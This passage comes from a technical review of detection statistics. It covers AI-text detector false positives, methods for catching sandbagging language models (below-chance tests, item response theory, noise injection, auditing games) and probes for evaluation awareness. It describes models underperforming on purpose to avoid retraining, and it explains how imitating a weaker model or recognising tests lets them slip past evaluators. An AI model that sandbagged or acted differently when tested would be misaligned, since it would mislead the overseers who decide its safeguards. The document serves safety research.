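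The choice of null hypothesis matters most for writers who use AI lightly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that when an AI model lightly edited published abstracts, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags are correct if the null hypothesis is that the writer used no AI, but they are false positives if the null hypothesis is that a person wrote most of the text. A school that allows AI grammar checks but bans AI-written essays needs a detector calibrated for the second hypothesis.

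Unaided readers are a weak alternative to automatic detectors. In *TURING* by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), 214 people judged 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by language models, and were right about 59% of the time. Two automatic tools reached 88%. Because half the texts were human-written, that accuracy is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 24%. The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.70, but this measures their agreement with GPTZero, not with the texts' true authorship.

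### Drift in human writing

A detector calibrated on texts from before November 2022 keeps its false positive rate only if people still write as they did then. If people pick up habits from the machine text they read, false positives will become more common. If human scores are normally distributed, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation towards machine scores would raise a false positive rate of 1% to about 1.7%.

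Published writing has clearly changed, and much of the change comes from people using language models. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language processing from the two years before and the two years after ChatGPT's release, and also examined 3,000 human passages that language models had rewritten. The papers changed in broadly the same ways as the rewritten passages, including longer words and a less varied vocabulary, so a detector that flags papers with these traits may be right.

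Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of drift in human language, because people can't run a live conversation through a chatbot. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that most words typical of AI had become moderately more common in unscripted spoken English since 2022. It doesn't name a cause, which would require following speakers over time and recording how much machine text they read. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites another study that found such words rising in academic podcasts. That study linked the rise to ChatGPT using a synthetic control, an estimate of how use of the words would have changed without ChatGPT. The link holds only if nothing else affected those words at the same time.

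Briefly using a model may not change a person's writing much. In a randomised trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who only asked a model for advice or information stayed close in content to essays written without one. Essays by people who relied on it heavily formed a separate cluster. But the trial tested only a single writing task, so it can't rule out slower changes over years.

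Writers may also start avoiding words associated with AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes earlier research which found that several words typical of AI became much less common in papers from early 2024, after it became widely known that they suggested chatbot use. Others, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. A detector or mixture estimate that relies on a fixed list of words can therefore overestimate or underestimate AI use.

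Updating the human reference sample is difficult because any text from 2026 may contain AI-generated writing. Using a detector to remove suspicious texts would also remove the human writing that most resembles AI output, so the new sample would understate the false positive rate for people who write that way. Essays written under supervision avoid this problem, but they are expensive to collect and may differ from what the same people write at home.

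## Detecting deliberate underperformance (sandbagging)

A tester who suspects sandbagging has no reference sample like the human writing used to calibrate text detectors, because a sandbagging model doesn't show how it answers when it tries. From a score of 60% alone, the tester can't tell whether the model did its best or could have scored 85%. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few.

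When a model's honest answers are missing, using another model's answers in their place can produce high but meaningless detection rates. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging with classifiers trained to tell deceptive text from honest text. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. They had learned to recognise the models, and could even tell one model's honest answers from another's.

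### Scores below guessing

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with people who may be faking memory loss. They don't know how well a patient would do with full effort, so symptom validity tests use guessing as the reference. The patient answers a series of questions, each with two choices. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half the questions right, and someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

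*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) applies this reasoning to a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing at random would get ten wrong in a row about 0.1% of the time.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 14 right. Someone guessing at random would average 25, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ¼ × ¾), or about 4.3. The model's score is about 2.5 standard deviations below that average, and a guesser would score 14 or lower only about 0.5% of the time. At the 5% level, the test flags any score of 17 or lower.

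This test doesn't require a reference sample from an honest model, because the distribution of scores from random guessing can be calculated. But it detects only models that score worse than guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 20, for an expected score of 85. If it deliberately gets half of the 80 wrong, it will score about 45, and the test won't flag it. Its expected score falls below 25, the expected score from guessing, only if it deliberately gets more than 60 of the 80 wrong.

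*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in laboratory studies, the below-chance rule catches 40% to 60% of people who fake a deficit and correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases. Nearly half of fakers avoid scoring below chance by mixing right and wrong answers so that they appear to be guessing.

Orthey and colleagues looked for traces of this mixing. In one version of their experiment, 37 students pretended to be red-green colour-blind and had to pick the green square on each of 100 trials. Their total scores did not distinguish them from simulated guessers (AUROC 0.53). The order of their answers distinguished them moderately well (AUROC 0.69), because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers too often.

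Practical tests often use a cut-off well above chance. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the patient sees 50 drawings and then picks each one out from a pair. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* gives the usual cut-off as 45 right out of 50, whereas a score significantly below chance would be 18 or less. The higher cut-off works because the task looks harder than it is, and people with real memory problems usually do well on it. Using this cut-off therefore requires knowing how genuine patients score.

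The method also depends on fakers not knowing how easy the task is. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* cites a finding that 48% of American lawyers thought they should tell clients about psychological tests. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of such tests.

### Position habits and shuffled options

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) reports a pilot test of the below-chance rule on three small language models. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. The prompt told the models to underperform deliberately and to act like a much weaker model. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

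Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring certain answer positions. It chose option E 32% of the time and F 26%, wherever the right answer was. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when Cacioli gave it the instruction.

Two of the models could avoid right answers. When the prompt asked for the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3%. The sandbagging prompt may explain the difference. A much weaker model would still score at or above chance, so a model that imitated it perfectly would too.

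Position habits can also cause false alarms. Suppose D is the right answer to only 14 of the 100 questions in the earlier example. A model that always answers D will score 14, which gives a p-value of 0.5%, even if it has no knowledge of the subject. The tester can prevent this by shuffling the options separately for each question. A model that ignores the content of the options then has a one in four chance of being right on each question, so the calculation for guessers applies.

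In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options by a random number of places on each question. Under the sandbagging prompt, Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it. The total variation distance between these two letter distributions was only 0.025, compared with 0.48 between the honest and sandbagging conditions. With a distance of 0.48, someone who saw the letter of a single answer could tell whether Llama was sandbagging about 74% of the time, if both conditions were equally common.

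When the right answer was at E, Llama got 72% of the rearranged questions right, well above its average of 38% when answering honestly. When the right answer was at A, it got 4% right. Llama gave the same letter before and after the change on only 37% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had decided in advance would confirm a position habit. The habit appeared in the overall distribution of letters, but Llama's choice on any one question still depended partly on the content of the options.

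An uneven distribution of letters might therefore reveal sandbagging even when the score is above chance. So far the evidence comes from one small model that followed an explicit instruction. Cacioli notes that the false positive rate is unknown, because other stressful or unusual prompts might have the same effect. Cacioli also notes that a more capable model might choose its wrong answers by content rather than by letter.

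### Other models as the reference

A tester can also compare the suspect with other models, using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. Its standard version assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. Researchers estimate ability, difficulty and discrimination together from the answers of many models.

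A *person-fit statistic* measures how surprising a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. The usual one, l_z, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers the model gave, subtracts the total expected at that ability, and divides by the total's standard deviation. A strongly negative value means that the model missed questions it should have got right, or got right questions it should have missed.

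Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of ten easy questions and a 30% chance for each of ten hard ones. If it gets nine easy and three hard questions right, l_z is 0. If it gets seven easy and five hard ones right, l_z is about −2.5. The total is 12 in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference. An earlier section described a similar case, in which a machine matched people's average but not their pattern of errors.

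Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They then tested person-fit on 196 harmful requests from one of these benchmarks, HarmBench. A "correct" answer there is generally a refusal, so the sandbagging models were hiding unsafe behaviour rather than ability. To induce sandbagging, the researchers used a prompt telling each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They added the prompt to every request (uniform sandbagging), or only to requests in the model's weakest category of harm or those with a trigger phrase (two forms of selective sandbagging).

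They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 models that had answered normally.

| Kind of sandbagging | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective sandbagging is easy to detect with person-fit because a model that refuses difficult requests in one category and complies with easier ones elsewhere produces an unlikely pattern of responses. The detection rate was at least 80% for each of the three prompt wordings, although each had only 10 or 11 runs. Person-fit usually misses a model that becomes more cautious about everything, because its responses look like those of an ordinary but more cautious model.

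To catch uniform sandbagging, the researchers compared the model's estimated ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate. The median shift was 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of a refusal from 50% to 84% on a request with a discrimination of 1. This check flagged 84% of the runs with uniform sandbagging. Flagging a model when either of the two tests gave an alarm caught 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging, but this rule also produces more false positives.

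If the model was already sandbagging when the tester made the earlier estimate, there will be no shift to detect. A model that isn't sandbagging can also shift, for instance because its developer has updated it. If one model in 50 sandbagged and person-fit caught 90% of those, only about 16% of its flags would be correct. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a flag as a reason to examine a model again, which suits these numbers better than treating it as proof of sandbagging.

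### The same model under changed conditions

The suspect model may be a better reference than other models if the tester can change something that affects sandbagging but not honest answers.

One method adds random noise to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise normally lowers a model's score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) uses a rise in the score as a sign of sandbagging, because the noise may have disrupted whatever was holding the score down.

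*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes another method, which is to ask each question in several wordings. A model that doesn't know the answer should make similar errors each time, whereas one that is underperforming deliberately has to choose its errors and may do so inconsistently. Lin and colleagues report that a consistency test of this kind detected 67% of sandbagging with a false positive rate of 5%.

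A tester can also try to make the same question look less like a test. The forum post *Playing Dumb* reports that three models instructed to do badly on evaluations did much worse on formally worded questions than on casual versions of the same questions. Runs without the instructions measured the effect of wording alone. This method works only if the model mistakes the casual version for ordinary use.

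*Propensities Please* (2026) instead changes what a model believes about the test by training it on invented documents. According to these documents, requests with a certain label belong to a test of dangerous skills, and models that score high will be trained to be less capable. The test itself consists of 20 ordinary data-analysis questions. A lower score with the label than without it suggests that the model is deliberately underperforming to avoid that training.

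Comparisons of this kind need to include every question, even those the model got wrong the first time. If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time with or without the label, and the tester keeps only the questions it got right without the label, its score will appear to fall from 100% to 80%.

### The auditing games

The most demanding trial of these methods so far comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people built five models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them.

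The red team trained its sandbagging models to do badly unless the input contained a password. The referee could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there, because each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The harmless models could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the blue team.

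The blue team had one honest reference model, the small Llama-3.1-8B. In the first phase, the team could spend 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team built | After phase one | After phase two |
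|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates Llama-3.1-8B on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues describe the results as worse than chance, but someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The team's stated probabilities may also be exaggerated, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the team gave a probability of at least 90%.

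**Reading transcripts.** Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because the red team had trained it to reproduce that model's probabilities for each next word. Harmless models often looked suspicious. An automated reader took Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on one benchmark as a possible sign of careful calibration. The blue team suspected Yew because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better, although Yew behaves just like the reference model. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, reading transcripts had worked fairly well and produced no false alarms.

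**Prompting.** The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that sandbaggers would improve more than honest models. Cedar improved less than Yew. Different harmless models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use one reference model to judge how much improvement was normal.

**Asking the model.** The sandbaggers' answers implied sandbagging no more often than the harmless models' answers did. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, from which the red team had built both sandbaggers, wrongly implied that it was sandbagging on 3 of 11 yes-or-no questions. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on 6 of 11.

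**Linear probes.** The blue team trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activations, recorded while the model pretended to be an honest or a dishonest person. The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed to detect Oak.

**Training on one example.** In phase two, the blue team trained models on a single correct solution to a task. This restored Cedar's hidden performance and revealed that it was sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, but a later check showed that one example would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training can greatly overstate how much a model was hiding.

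Training on one example also helped honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a science benchmark, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Part of the gain can come from selection, because the blue team trained for many rounds and kept the best round. If chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten independent scores will be about 4.6 points above the average. The honest reference model therefore has to go through the same selection.

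Noise injection, which Taylor and colleagues tried after the game, has the same weakness because it uses the best score across several noise levels. Scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they were not. That difference is too small to reliably identify an individual sandbagging model.

Cedar illustrates that a model that imitates genuine weakness closely enough can defeat any test based only on its scores. Tests that use other information may still work. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. With this add-on, the sandbaggers from the auditing games reported some form of sandbagging more often than any model that did not sandbag, but they did not describe their actual behaviour correctly. This result came after the models' identities were public, so it is weaker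 evidence than success in a blind game would be.

### A likelihood-ratio test for strategic behaviour

A tester who can predict how a strategic model would behave can calculate the distribution of its scores. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, do this for a simulated agent. (A bandit problem is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards.)

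The evaluation has 50 rounds. In each, the agent picks one of five actions and receives a danger score between 0 and 90. The most dangerous action averages 78.4 and the safest 2.4. The agent's goal is high scores, but if its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. If the total stays below the threshold, they release it, and it can then act freely for a fixed number of further rounds.

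Under the calculated best strategy for a threshold of 1,000, the agent takes the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten rounds, then mixes in safer ones to stay under the limit. It is more cautious when it expects more rounds of freedom.

Let f₀ be the probability of the observed scores under this strategy, and f₁ their probability for an honestly incompetent agent, which always takes the safest action. The test rejects the null hypothesis if f₁/f₀ exceeds a cut-off. The researchers can calculate both probabilities exactly, unlike someone testing a document, so this is the most powerful test available.

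The null hypothesis is that the agent is sandbagging, so rejecting it clears the agent. As with the rewriting procedure in the previous section, the guarantee therefore limits how often the test clears a sandbagging agent, but not how often it fails to clear an honest one.

In simulations with 10,000 runs for each type of agent, the test separated strategic agents from incompetent ones almost perfectly when the threshold was 500. When the threshold was 100 and the agent expected 100 rounds of freedom, the test was almost useless. A threshold of 100 is so strict that even an agent that always takes the safest action stays below it only about 45% of the time. To survive, a strategic agent must take the safest action almost every time, so it behaves like an incompetent one.

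Strict limits on dangerous behaviour can therefore make sandbagging harder to detect. But the agent acts on what it believes, so Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping it from knowing how strict the test is or how much freedom it would have afterwards.

The test is optimal only if one of its two hypotheses is true. A moderately capable honest agent would fit neither, and the ratio could favour either one. An agent that knew about the test could also give up some reward to look less competent. Nobody can yet write down the strategy of a real language model in this way, so the study is best read as describing when scores could reveal sandbagging in principle.

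### Other causes of a low score

A significant result rejects one account of honest behaviour, such as guessing or answering like the other models in a cohort. Before concluding that the model failed on purpose, the tester has to rule out other ways an honest model could have produced the result.

Refusals can also push a score below the level expected from guessing. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 four-option questions because they sound dangerous, and guesses the other 60. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the model's expected score is 15, about as low as the score of 14 in the first example. The same happens if the scoring program can't read 40 of the answers. Testers should therefore count refusals and unreadable answers separately, and compare only the remaining answers with guessing.

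A score far below chance on shuffled questions, with refusals removed, is the strongest evidence of sandbagging that scores alone can provide, because it shows that the model's choices depended on which answer was right. An honest model can still score this low if the wrong answers match a common misconception, or if it misreads the instructions and picks the worst option. Easy questions can help separate these cases, because a model that was only misled by difficult questions should get them right.

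If a model scores higher after a change of prompt or a little training, its first score understated its ability. The cause is often poor prompting. For example, an honest model may not have understood the expected format, which one worked solution would make clear. Developers can also create hidden underperformance by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and training against refusals that removes only explicit refusals. Such a model hides an ability without any plan to deceive. Even Cedar may have had only a trained reflex to answer like a weaker model.

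The cause of underperformance may not matter for a decision about safeguards, because a dangerous ability is equally dangerous whether the model hid it or the tester failed to bring it out. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models on correct examples of the task before measuring them, instead of trying to prove sandbagging first. But open-ended research may have no correct examples to train on, and a model might perform well on the tasks it was trained on while still sandbagging on others. Training on other tasks did not reveal Oak's hacking ability. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without having been trained to.

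The cause of underperformance matters to someone deciding whether to trust a model's other answers, but there is still little evidence about it. The UK AI Security Institute's updates, *White Box Control at UK AISI*, report no overt signs of sandbagging in recent test runs of leading models. This is evidence against clumsy sandbagging, but the blue team found no overt signs in Cedar's transcripts either.

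## Whether models can tell evaluation from deployment

A model can hide an ability or a bad habit from its testers only if tests differ from ordinary use and the model picks up the difference. Studies of evaluation awareness often treat this as a single property, but it involves four separate claims:

1. Evaluation transcripts differ from deployment transcripts.
2. A model can classify them when asked.
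3. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text, encode the difference.
4. The model acts on the difference.

Any classifier can show that evaluation and deployment transcripts differ. The size of the difference limits how much a model's behaviour can change between the two. If the total variation distance (TV) between evaluation and deployment inputs were 0.05, a model's refusal rate could differ by at most 5 percentage points. But even when the transcripts differ, a model may fail to tell them apart, encode the difference without reporting it, or recognise a test and behave as usual.

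### Asking models to classify transcripts

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from an evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task.

People did better. Devbunova (2026) gives the human baseline as about 0.92 in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) quote 0.819 in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and compare it with models' results on chat transcripts. The lower figure probably applies to chats alone.

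Needham and colleagues chose their five questions using one model, GPT-4.1, whereas Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each judge model. Li and colleagues started with 413 evaluation transcripts, 333 deployment transcripts and a list of 20 questions, such as whether the purpose of an interaction is to get useful output or to assess the model. They tried every set of up to five questions, 21,699 in all, on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the set with the highest AUROC. A transcript's score is the share of the chosen questions to which the judge answers "evaluation".

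The best of so many question sets will score higher on the transcripts used to choose it than on new ones. In a check with four judges, the chosen questions still did well on other transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing questions separately for each judge raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over the earlier fixed set, but three of the six judges did not improve.

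Across 12 judges, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. By the formula in the section on AI-written text, an AUROC of 0.89 requires a TV of at least 0.53 between the two collections. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored highest in their family, so today's leading models may do better.

The answer also depends on how "evaluation" is defined in the question. GPT-5.4 almost never judged that tasks from a software benchmark were meant to measure performance, yet it nearly always attributed the same transcripts to a benchmark. In another case, a request for a spreadsheet included a note that the final message would be graded. Claude and Gemini treated the note as decisive, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that people review work in real workplaces too.

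### The effect of who wrote the transcript

Li and colleagues found that judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. They had six models each judge deployment transcripts from all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least evaluation-like, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for transcripts by GPT models and 0.60 for those by Gemini models. The writer accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, although all the transcripts came from real use.

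Users may give different models different tasks, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the first request and response of each conversation. The model that wrote the response then accounted for 2.8% of the variance. This share fell to 1.0% when each judge replaced the original response with its own, so most of the effect came from the style of the responses.

This matters because most of the agentic evaluation transcripts come from the judge model itself. If other models wrote the deployment transcripts, the judge can partly separate the two collections by author, as the lie detectors in the previous section did. Any judge will also look better if the deployment collection contains many Claude transcripts.

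The simplest remedy is to use deployment transcripts from the judge's own family of models. These may not exist for an unreleased model, so Li and colleagues propose a correction:

1. Group the deployment transcripts by the writer's family and by whether they are chats or agentic tasks.
2. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its group's average.
3. Convert that number to the scale of the judge's own family, using that family's average and standard deviation.
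4. Add 90% of the original score to 10% of the converted one.

Suppose a transcript scores 0.9 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so it is one standard deviation above average. If the judge's own family has an average of 0.4 and the same standard deviation, the converted score is 0.7 and the corrected score is 0.88.

The correction raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought it close to the result with same-family transcripts. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties. With five questions, a score can take only six values, so many evaluation and deployment transcripts have the same score, and each tied pair counts as half a success. The correction can break these ties because it changes only the deployment scores. In the example, a deployment transcript that scored 1 would fall to 0.98, just below every evaluation transcript that scored 1.

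If 60% of evaluation transcripts and 15% of deployment transcripts scored 1, breaking those ties would raise AUROC by 0.045. A 1% blend would break them as well as a 10% blend. This may be why almost all of the movement in the ranking of judges towards the same-family ranking happened within the first 5% of blending. The gain in AUROC is therefore a poor measure of how much the writer's identity had distorted the results.

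### How a linear probe works

A linear probe looks for the difference in a model's activations instead of its answers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of activations for every token. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B as follows:

1. Write a question with two possible answers, one that fits a test and one that fits deployment. For example, the question may ask whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" and "no" as the answers.
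2. Run the model on the question with each answer, and record the activations at the answer's token.
3. Average the activations over about 200 such pairs, subtract the deployment average from the test average, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v.
4. To score a new prompt, multiply each token's activations by v, number by number, add up the products, and average the sums over all the tokens.

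Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, and their averages were (3, 1) for the test answers and (1, 1) for the deployment answers. The difference is (2, 0), so v is (1, 0), and a new prompt's score is the average of its first activation. The subtraction cancels everything the paired prompts have in common, such as topic.

Nguyen and colleagues built probes from six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers and tested them on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from evaluations and half from deployment. The probe they chose, from layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for prompt length, and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

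The best layer was chosen using the same 400 prompts, which favours the probe. But the best of 80 scores unrelated to the labels would typically reach only about 0.57, so this selection can't explain the result.

### Format or context

A probe that separates two datasets shows that they differ, which any classifier might find, but not that the model represents being in a test. Most evaluation prompts are benchmark questions with a rigid layout, and most deployment prompts are informal requests, so a probe can succeed by detecting the layout alone.

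Devbunova tested this objection on Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from user requests of similar length. Devbunova then used another language model to rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and trained a paired probe on all four kinds of prompt in the table so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as evaluations.

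| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect layout. Making user requests more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect on it.

The paired probe may only have learned to recognise the four datasets, though Devbunova concludes that it learned the real distinction. The opening line of a conversation usually contains no sign that it comes from a benchmark, so a perfect score on such lines is suspicious. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations.

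The same problem affects models' answers. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts, and the best AUROC was 0.714. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because the model had been relying mainly on format.

### Random controls and scores below 0.5

One reply to the objection is that random probes fail where the real probe succeeds, but whether they fail depends on how the tester treats an AUROC below 0.5.

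An AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as one of 0.7, because negating the score turns one into the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a value below 0.5 as separation in the opposite direction from the expected one. Only values near 0.5 indicate little separation. The same reasoning applied in an earlier section to judges whose verdicts become accurate when reversed.

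Probes often give reversed scores. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) explains that the probe's direction comes from answer tokens, whereas the score averages over all tokens in a prompt. A high score can therefore indicate either evaluation or deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) avoids the problem by plotting |AUROC − 0.5| for each layer, so AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.2. Using the probe as a detector still requires labelled prompts to determine whether high scores indicate evaluation or deployment.

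The sign of a direction also affects the random control. A random draw is equally likely to produce v or −v, and their AUROCs add up to 1. The average over many random directions is therefore close to 0.5, even if each of them separates the data well. If the 0.517 that Nguyen and colleagues report is an average, some of the individual random probes could have AUROCs of 0.3 or 0.7.

A fair control scores random directions with the same measure and the same method of choosing the best layer, if one was used. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) made this kind of comparison using |AUROC − 0.5|. Directions that contained no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. This can happen with SAD because its evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its deployment prompts are real requests, which differ in so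 many ways that an arbitrary direction can pick up some of the difference.

### Transfer to new data

Another reply is that probes work on data unlike the prompts they were built from. Nguyen and colleagues applied their chosen probe to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classified as tests 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of the AI Liar prompts, which are short and resemble real situations. Unlike Devbunova's probes, it classified many safety prompts as tests, so the two groups' probes may be measuring different things.

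Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from only 16 pairs of prompts, which differed in whether they described the other party as a real user or an AI evaluator. The probes separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real chats in all six models tested, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

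Heidari and colleagues argue that the probe is unlikely to rely on surface features because the pairs are so closely matched. The pairs used to build the probe are matched, but the benchmark and the chats still differ in topic, style and length. If a mention of an evaluator and a formal question both shift activations along v, the probe will separate the datasets even if the model doesn't represent the question as a test.

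Nayan and colleagues reworded the SAD prompts without changing their topic. This lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8% in the worst case, but probes trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The distinction in the activations is therefore robust to rewording, but the probes may be recognising the unchanged topic of the SAD questions.

### Model size and layer depth

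If probes measure evaluation awareness, they could show whether it grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it grows with size, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The distance of the best AUROC from 0.5 approximately followed a power law, so each doubling of model size multiplied that distance by a roughly constant factor. The main analysis leaves out Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, because their training data may have included some of the benchmarks.

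Manek tested more sizes within each family and found no consistent relationship between size and AUROC. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and partly recovered in larger models. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586 as size increased. When Manek gave the models the beginnings of SAD questions to complete, none reproduced the originals closely, which is evidence against simple memorisation.

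Noël shows that the wording of the prompts used to build a probe can make its AUROC either rise or fall with model size. He paired six descriptions of an evaluation with six of deployment, always around the same task text. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, 21 of the 36 pairs gave a positive correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size, and 15 gave a negative one. Changing only the deployment description moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

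Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test prompts. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Adding wordings would make the ranking of models more reliable, but adding test prompts would barely help. So neither published trend can establish whether awareness grows with model size.

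The layer where a probe works best also varies. In the 2025 scaling results, it was an early or middle layer for most models. Manek found it near the end of the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, but within the first few layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones. He cautiously suggests that larger models may encode evaluation context in a more abstract form that is available in earlier layers.

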